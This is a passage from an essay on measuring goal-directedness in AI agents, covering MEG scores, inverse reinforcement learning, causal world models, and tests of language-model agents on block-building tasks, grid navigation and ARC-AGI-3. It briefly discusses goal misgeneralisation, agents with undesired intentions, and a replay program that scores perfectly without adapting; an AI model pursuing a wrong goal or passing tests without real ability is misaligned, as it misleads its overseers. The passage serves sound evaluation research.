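MEG_U(π; w) = max over β of Σ_i w_i · E_π,i [ log π_β(D | s, i) − log 1/|D| ]

Suppose a signal tells a two-setting thermostat whether its wires are normal or swapped, but the thermostat's rule ignores the signal. If the wires are swapped in a share *q* of rooms, it makes the room comfortable in the remaining 1 − *q*. A soft-optimal policy that uses the signal has the same chance of choosing the right setting in every room, and the best prediction sets this chance to 1 − *q*. The score is therefore:

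MEG = log 2 + (1 − q) log(1 − q) + q log q

| Share of rooms with swapped wires | Thermostat that ignores the wiring | Controller that checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 (signed: −0.37) | 0.69 |

When every room has normal wires, the thermostat and the controller are indistinguishable. Swapping the wires in a tenth of the rooms nearly halves the thermostat's score, and swapping them in half the rooms reduces it to zero. The controller keeps its full score because it changes its setting when the effect of each setting changes. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects sensitivity to the effects of actions. When more than half the rooms have swapped wires, the thermostat's unsigned score rises again, so the signed version is safer here.

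The third step matters because β can be negative. If we fitted a separate β to each kind of wiring, we could describe the thermostat as perfectly pursuing comfort in normal rooms and perfectly avoiding it in the others. Both scores and their average would be 0.69. When we fit one β to the whole mixture, we have to use the same goal to explain the thermostat's behavior in both kinds of room.

The second step matters even more. If the model contains no signal, a policy can respond only to the temperature. The thermostat's rule is then the best available as long as fewer than half the rooms have swapped wires, and its MEG is 0.69. At exactly one half, no policy can do better than chance, and the score drops to zero. The thermostat's failure to use the signal counts against it only if the modeller includes the signal in the model.

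### Who picks the interventions?

The score in this example depends almost entirely on how the cases are weighted. One option is to weight them by how often they occur in practice. Electricians seldom swap wires, and if they do so in one room in a thousand, the thermostat scores about 0.69. This weighting is reasonable for predicting how comfortable ordinary rooms will be, but bad for finding out what a system would do if its actions had different effects, because the relevant cases barely affect the score.

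With equal weights, the score depends on which conditions are listed, so equal weights are less neutral than they look. With only "normal wires" and "swapped wires" on the list, the thermostat scores zero. Adding eight kinds of draught that it can handle raises its score to 0.37. A manufacturer could raise the score further by listing more such draughts.

We could also let an opponent choose the intervention that maximizes the system's *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result in that situation. The opponent should use regret rather than the lowest utility. If the heating is broken in one room, every controller gets a utility of −1 there, so the lowest utility would be −1 for all of them and wouldn't distinguish them. Their regret in that room is zero, because none could do better. With swapped wires, the best possible utility is 1 and the thermostat gets −1, so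 its regret is 2. The worst-case regret is therefore 2 for the thermostat and 0 for the controller that checks its wires, whatever the weights.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the same idea for training. A program called the adversary tries to pick training levels where the agent's regret is high. They prove in their second theorem that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on every distribution over the same set of levels. A policy pursuing the wrong goal couldn't satisfy this condition, because the adversary would keep choosing the levels where it failed. The theorem assumes that the trainers can use those levels and that the reward in them is correct.

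Adversaries are less reliable in practice. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, every method that used an adversary worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. The strongest combination worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return exactly. In the game with keys and chests, one adversary with a cruder estimate of regret did worse than ordinary training. If distinguishing levels never occurred, an adversary could help only if it could create them by editing other levels. Using an adversary removes the need to choose weights, but someone still has to decide which changes are possible.

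### Identifying a reward by choosing environments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much an experimenter could learn with complete freedom to choose. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They separate two kinds of ambiguity:

- *Representational*: the same preferences can be written in different units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A constant reward also fits any behaviour whatever.
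- *Experimental*: two reward functions agree on the best behaviour in the environments observed so far, but would disagree in others.

No experiment can remove representational ambiguity, but it does little harm. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralisation to experimental ambiguity, which experiments can remove. Amin and Singh's procedure assigns a value to each of *d* states, such as squares in a grid.

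First, the experimenter pairs up the squares and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other square in the pair. Its choice shows which square it values at least as highly as the other. One environment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best square. A similar series of rounds finds the worst. The experimenter gives the best square a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0.

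Next, from every other square, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that sends it permanently to either the best square or the worst. If it would rather stay than take a 50 per cent chance of the best square, staying is worth at least 0.5, and the next gamble offers a 75 per cent chance. Each round halves the uncertainty about every square at once. For 100 squares and an accuracy of 0.01, three searches of seven rounds each take about 21 environments. Their Theorem 4 proves that this works for any reward function that isn't constant, and that the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

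Because few experimenters can rearrange the world so freely, Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like square *y*, which lies on the way. Other mazes can separate these explanations, for example by showing that the mouse prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four. For an experimenter limited to building walls, Amin and Singh propose always choosing the maze guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. Their Theorem 5 shows that this strategy rules out nearly as much as the best possible plan, using only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

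They tested the idea on simulated 10-by-10 mazes with a reward of 10 in one square, 1 in five others and 0 in the rest. Even with the best of 100 single mazes, the estimated reward of at least one square was typically wrong by more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, but aims to generalise to unobserved tasks.

The assumptions are strong. The agent must have a single reward function over a fixed set of states, know how each new environment works, and behave optimally in all of them. The experimenter must also know how each environment works and, for the main result, see the agent's whole policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists similar assumptions and describes them as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

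The most important of these assumptions for measuring goal-directedness is that the agent finds a new best policy whenever its actions have new effects. The theorem therefore can't establish that an agent meets the third reading, because it assumes this from the start. But a failure of the procedure can be informative. If we infer a reward from the ordinary thermostat's behaviour with normal wires, a comfortable room seems to have at least as high a reward as an uncomfortable one. With swapped wires, the reverse seems true. Only a constant reward satisfies both conditions, so no goal concerning comfort explains the thermostat's behaviour in both environments.

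### Adapting to many changes requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that keeps doing well after many different interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model represents which variables affect which and how strongly.

A forecasting example shows how to extract such a model from an agent's decisions. Suppose an agent forecasts rain or no rain and gets 1 point if it is right. We want to find *p*, the chance of rain after cloud-seeding that its forecasts imply. We tell it that someone will seed the clouds with probability *r* and will otherwise prevent rain. The overall chance of rain is then *rp*, so "rain" becomes the better forecast when *rp* passes ½. If the agent switches its forecast when *r* reaches 0.625, then *p* must be 0.8. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many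 switching points like this to recover the entire causal graph and its probabilities.

Their theorems apply under these conditions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect its utility. A weather forecast meets this condition, but a move in CoinRun doesn't, because it changes where the player is.
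- The agent knows which change has occurred and does well after every mixture of *local interventions*. These replace a variable's value according to a rule that ignores the other variables, for example by fixing it, shifting it or reversing it.

Theorem 1 states that, for almost all such tasks, optimal policies for every mixture determine the causal model of everything that affects the utility. "Almost all" excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome fluctuates but not its average. Theorem 2 covers agents with some regret. When the regret is small, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it, though weak causal links may be missing. Theorem 3 gives the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these changes.

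This explains why the third reading is much more demanding when the range of changes is wide. A thermostat needs only one extra instruction to cope with swapped wires, but no short list of fallback responses could cope with every mixture of interventions. The result concerns the information a system contains, not how the system stores it. An observer could also reconstruct the causal model from an enormous table that listed the best policy for every change, even if nothing inside the system resembled a graph.

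### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

Richens and Everitt assume we can see what an agent does after every intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who has seen the agent only in its original environment and wants to predict what it will do after that environment changes. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility according to its own model of the world, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the original environment.

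Even this competent agent can be unpredictable. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. Patients' blood pressure also affects their health, and in 40 per cent of patients it has a certain value. The system then has to treat people who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that value. Two models of the world agree perfectly with everything observed so far but recommend different treatments:

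| Treatment | Good outcomes so far | After the change, first model | After the change, second model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Forty per cent of patients already had the relevant blood pressure. B produced good outcomes in all of them and A in half, which contributes 0.2 to B's overall advantage. Nobody has seen what happens to the other 60 per cent at this blood pressure, and they could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6. B's overall advantage after the change could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, depending on the model. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment as the better one.

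Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision. When the system has no other information about the patient and its decision doesn't affect the variable that changes, the condition is that the advantage already observed at the new value is greater than the share of cases in which that value didn't occur. The observed advantage can't exceed the share of cases in which the value did occur, so the condition can be met only if the value occurred more than half the time. Behaviour on levels with the coin always at the end therefore can't establish what an agent would do with the coin in the middle, at least if we treat a whole run as one decision.

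Theorem 2 shows how observations from several environments narrow the range. By contrast, Theorem 3 covers an agent that learns that the rules for some variable have changed, but not how. An observer who knows no more than this about the change can't rule out any decision, however much of the agent's earlier behaviour is on record.

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the utility is known. Suppose the medical system pursues its own version of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90 per cent of the cases where that measure is good. The lowest possible advantage of B over A falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the two versions of health are unrelated, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and past behaviour provides no help.

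An observer of CoinRun may be uncertain about both the agent's goal and its model of the world. An agent that wanted the coin but assumed that coins are always at the end would also run past one in the middle of a level. The permeable wall provides some evidence against this explanation. In training, the coin was always just in front of the wall, so an agent looking for it there should have stopped or turned back, but this agent kept going.

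## Tests on language-model agents

An experimenter can tell a language model its goal in one sentence, which nobody could do with the CoinRun agent. But if the model then fails, it may have lacked the ability or not used it. Two studies try to distinguish these explanations, one by measuring what the models can do and the other by examining a model's internal activity. Neither study reverses the effects of a model's actions. Newer tests, in which models play games with unexplained controls, come closer to doing so.

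### Comparing a model with its own abilities

The goal-directedness score in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, separates effort from ability with this formula:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

*R* is the total reward from the task, π is the model's policy, and π₀ chooses actions at random. The maximum is over all policies π* that the model's abilities allow.

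Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two of four blocks, whose heights are spread evenly between 5 and 10 cm. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. A model that measures the blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm scores 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A model that also averages 16.2 cm, but measures too poorly to do better, scores 1. MEG would give both models the same score for tower height.

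To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on the parts of each task. For the tower task, they asked it to estimate the height of one block. It could take as many measurements as it liked, each with a random error, typically 10 per cent of the height. They recorded the errors in its final estimates, added similar errors to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task, and calculated how tall the tower would be if the model picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They averaged the results of 10,000 such simulations.

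There were four main tasks:

- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- *Cognitive effort*: divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible, and state the answer.
- *Plan and execute*: do the same, but also build the towers one move at a time.
- *Combined*: do all of this without knowing the heights beforehand.

These tasks are all small. They used at most five blocks, which can be divided into two towers in only 15 ways.

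### Fewer measurements in a bigger task

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. On plan and execute, both scored very high even though no model did the task perfectly. On the two tasks that required measuring, they seemed to score slightly below 1, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of the other models scored further below 1, and the ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks.

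Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, then went ahead without doing so and built towers that were not the best possible.

Models often do worse when they have more text to keep track of, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so the length of the text wasn't the main cause. Adding "Really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers a little, and telling it that nothing really mattered made them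 worse. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measuring ability allowed.

The method's weak point is that the ability tests also require effort. In published examples of the single-block test, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three measurements and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after five, though both could have taken fifty. A model that is equally careless in the small and large tests will score 1. Everitt and colleagues' results support their assumption that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones, but they show only that models try harder on the small tasks, not that they try as hard as they can. The score is therefore better read as a comparison of effort between two settings.

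All eight models are now several generations out of date, so we can learn little about current models from their ranking. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often invented the environment's replies. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measures a different property with a similar name, "blind goal-directedness", in agents that operate a computer. Another language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent had undesired intentions and whether it fully carried them out. This measures whether agents pursue a task in the wrong way, whereas the block tasks measure whether they pursue it too little.

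### Slips and falling towers

To test recovery from disturbance, the plan and execute task gave each action a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In one run, a model tried to pick up block *a* and got *b* instead, but recovered by putting *b* down and trying again. It then made an unrelated mistake, stacking *a* on the wrong block, contrary to its own plan, and failed the task with towers that were far from equal.

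The slips don't test whether the model responds to what its actions bring about. An attempt to pick up *a* still works at least 80 per cent of the time, so it is still the best way to get *a*, just as choosing to go right was still best for the mouse on slightly slippery ice. The model was also told about each slip, so it didn't have to notice it.

The goal-directedness score doesn't measure recovery either, because the separate test of building ability included the same slips. A model that never recovered in either test would have a low estimated ability but could still score close to 1. Performance on the building test is more informative about recovery. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built the requested towers almost perfectly despite the slips, which is good evidence that they could recover. They lost this advantage when they also had to work out which towers to build.

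A separate task tested persistence. The model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height. The environment reported strong wind as the cause and let the model stop or start again. One version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again and finished. Ranking the models by average tower height gave the same order as the main tasks, except for the Gemini models.

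Rebuilding matches one of Russell's marks, that action usually continues until the organism reaches the goal. But the second tower goes up in the same way as the first, like the sparrows' nests in the gutter. It can also be sensible for a model to stop after reading that the wind makes building very difficult. Everitt and colleagues raise a related problem with counting a model's measurements. Language models sometimes get stuck repeating an output, so a high count may reflect a habit. Devaluation tests separate habits from goal-directed actions in animals, and a comparable test here would involve telling the model halfway through that the block's height no longer mattered.

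### A mirrored grid and swapped controls

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, tests how well GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigates a grid. At each step, the model received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chose to move up, down, left or right. The prompt stated the goal, asked for the shortest route and explained each action.

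The researchers checked whether each of the model's moves lay on a shortest path. They used 300 grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some with no inner walls and others as dense as mazes, and ran the model ten times on each. On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal, and on the largest, 78.7 per cent. The figure was 100 per cent on open grids and 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes.

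They then changed each grid without changing the length of the best path, by reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to any measure of performance. For success rate and accuracy, the smallest of the eight *p*-values was 0.18. The model's moves therefore depended on where the goal and walls were, not on a preference for, say, going right.

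This tests variation with circumstances. The model has to send different commands to reach the same end, but each command still does what the prompt describes. To test sensitivity to what actions bring about, someone would have to leave the grid alone and change the commands. A corridor shows the difference:

| Grid | Controls | Goal on the display | Correct command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Normal | Right | RIGHT |
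| Mirrored | Normal | Left | LEFT |
| Original | Left and right swapped | Right | LEFT |
| Mirrored | Left and right swapped | Left | RIGHT |

Mirroring the grid and swapping the controls both reverse the correct command, but the fixed rule "send the command that points towards the goal" works in the first two rows and fails in the last two. GPT-OSS-20B could have succeeded on mirrored grids by using a rule like this, though in a maze the command would have to point along the path.

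Secretly swapping the controls in this experiment would be an unfair test. The prompt contained only the current grid, with no record of earlier moves, so the model couldn't have learned that LEFT had just moved it right. For a fair test, the experimenter would have to include that record or describe the new controls in the prompt.

### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues also blocked the way to the goal with a locked door and put a key elsewhere in the grid. The model reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, and 97.2 per cent of its moves were optimal. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

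Removing the door comes closer to the third reading than rotating the grids does, because it changes what picking up the key achieves. It resembles the causal test's check for terminal edges, which cuts the link between a means and its end. GPT-OSS-20B mostly passed, collecting the key in every run where it was needed and in about one in six where it wasn't. The agent that hoarded keys in the game with chests did much worse. However, GPT-OSS-20B could see that the door was missing, so it never had to discover the change by acting.

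In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. An agent with no preference would take each path half the time, but the model might favour one path for reasons unrelated to the key. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without the key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A simpler possible explanation for the detours is that the model gave too much weight to an instruction in its prompt. The prompt described at length how keys and doors work and marked as important that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door. Replacing the key with an unexplained symbol, or removing that instruction, would help show which explanation is right.

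### Reading a map from internal activity

A model that takes a wrong turn might not be pursuing the goal, or it might have the goal's location wrong. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't distinguish these cases, citing Bellot and colleagues, and Rajcic and Søgaard. They therefore used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity.

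One probe predicted what each square contained from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. On grids where its accuracy was 76 per cent, a simpler linear probe's was only 39 per cent. The first probe's maps usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but captured walls poorly.

The researchers then checked the model's moves against these maps. On average, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

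I find this only partly convincing. When a goal is diagonally across an open space, two of the four moves are optimal, so even a badly wrong map would make many mistakes look optimal. The study doesn't compare the decoded maps with random ones. Also, when a move looked wrong on the decoded map, it was usually right on the real grid (87 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 61 per cent on the largest). In those cases the error was probably in the probe's map, and the model had more accurate information than the map showed.

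Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from the model's internal activity. It got the next move right 66 per cent of the time using activity from after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent using activity from before. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3 per cent of the time, using activity from before reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activity therefore contains some information about a plan, mostly about its first steps.

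A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether the model uses the information, Arghal and colleagues replaced part of its activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer did not change the chosen move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing all the layers at once did change it, but doing this at the part of the text that describes the grid is nearly the same as showing the model another grid. These results leave open whether the decoded maps guide the model's moves.

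### Games with unexplained controls

Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding squares until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. The researchers dropped this version of the test because they couldn't separate a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

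The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, went further and gave players no instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, each displayed on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, a player may have up to five keys, have an undo button and be able to click on a square. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026).

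Before including a game, the foundation had ten members of the public try it, and at least two had to finish it. A model's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a typical successful human:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent for that level. Exploration adds to the number of actions, but thinking doesn't. The foundation caps the score for unusually fast solutions and gives later levels more weight.

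Unlike the mirrored grids, these games test whether a player chooses actions by what they turn out to do. A player has to do this to succeed in many unfamiliar games, just as the network had to discover the good lever in each episode. *Memento 3* (2026) describes the controls as having "initially unknown semantics" and gives one way to learn them, which is to consider many possible models of the game and discard each one that an observation contradicts.

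The games have to be new to the player, though. The foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. It contains a solution to each game but can't adapt it. MEG measured on a single game would not distinguish this program from a player that can adapt. In the first level of one public game, random play wins once in 355 attempts, so any player that always wins, including the replay program, gets a MEG for winning of log 355, or about 5.9. Swapping two keys would reveal the program's inability to adapt, as does testing it on a private game it has never seen.

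ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes in detail how a recent model plays. In one game, Astra's notes listed which square to click for each operation, such as "rotate=(49,18)". In a maze with guards, where it had access to a programming tool, it wrote one program to find routes, another to predict the guards' patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what it observed. An agent needs a check like the third program to discover that its controls have changed.

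ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out unexplained controls, but it doesn't change the controls after the player has learned them. If the same key moves the player up in many games, a model can also guess some of the controls from experience. A stricter test would let a model finish several levels, swap two keys without warning, and count the moves it takes to recover. Macfarlane's rats needed a single run to adjust after he changed the movements that got them through the maze. A model that takes longer to recover than it took to learn the original keys would be relying on something like a habit.

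### One model, two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to almost perfect within six months. The table shows results on 55 games that the foundation keeps private. The first four results date from the benchmark's release in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the next two.

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
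| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its private reasoning | 99.9% |

The last two rows show results for the same model with different *harnesses*. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and compressed long conversations. With that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96 per cent of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100 per cent with a harness of this kind.

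A harness can easily hide a model's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and compress its history. It would have been wrong to conclude from the official result that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, or that it had reached the limit of its ability. In the formula from Everitt and colleagues, a test of ability that withholds memory makes the achievable performance look too low, and therefore makes the goal-directedness score too high.

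A harness can also add abilities that come from its designers. On a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had developed on a few other public games. On another game, it scored 0 with and without the harness. As with the thermostat, the designers may have done part of the adapting before the test began. ARC Prize therefore now reports results for both the standard harness and the one that uses a provider's own memory features.

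*DiG-bench* (2026) controls for ability better by having a model play the same game with and without the rules. If the model wins only when it has the rules, it can play the game but can't discover how to play. If it loses even with the rules, the game is too hard for it, and the result can't be used to judge discovery. *DiG-bench* also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five without the rules, although it had scored 0.40 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 itself.

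This suggests that much of its trouble was in reading or reasoning about the pictures. The ARC Prize Foundation had argued that perception wasn't the limit, because models could solve some games with a suitable harness. The two results are hard to compare because the text versions don't reproduce all the spatial puzzles and the public games are easier than the private ones. But on either result, the low scores of March 2026 were not evidence that the models couldn't learn what unfamiliar actions do.

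### Goals that come from the prompt

In all of these tests, the goal comes from outside the model. Everitt and colleagues asked for towers, and Arghal and colleagues named the square to reach. The ARC-AGI-3 prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win" but leaves out what counts as winning. Finding the win condition seems closer to working out what the game's designer had in mind than to setting one's own goals, which is how the foundation describes it, since a player who preferred to make patterns with the coloured squares would score nothing.

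MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction in MEG's target, but this helps only if the instruction varies, as it did for the dog that fetched either a ball or a stick. If every prompt asks the model to reach the square marked G, a model that follows instructions behaves the same as one that always goes to G. An experimenter could tell them apart by keeping the grid the same and asking the model to reach the key, or to stay as far from G as possible.

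A model may also have goals that the prompt doesn't mention. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops after one measurement could be giving up some height for brevity. It would score as less goal-directed under their formula, though it might be using its abilities fully to pursue both goals together. Imposing a fixed penalty for each extra word would help to test this. If the model measured less as the penalty rose and more as it fell, its short answers would be part of a trade-off and not just a failure to try.
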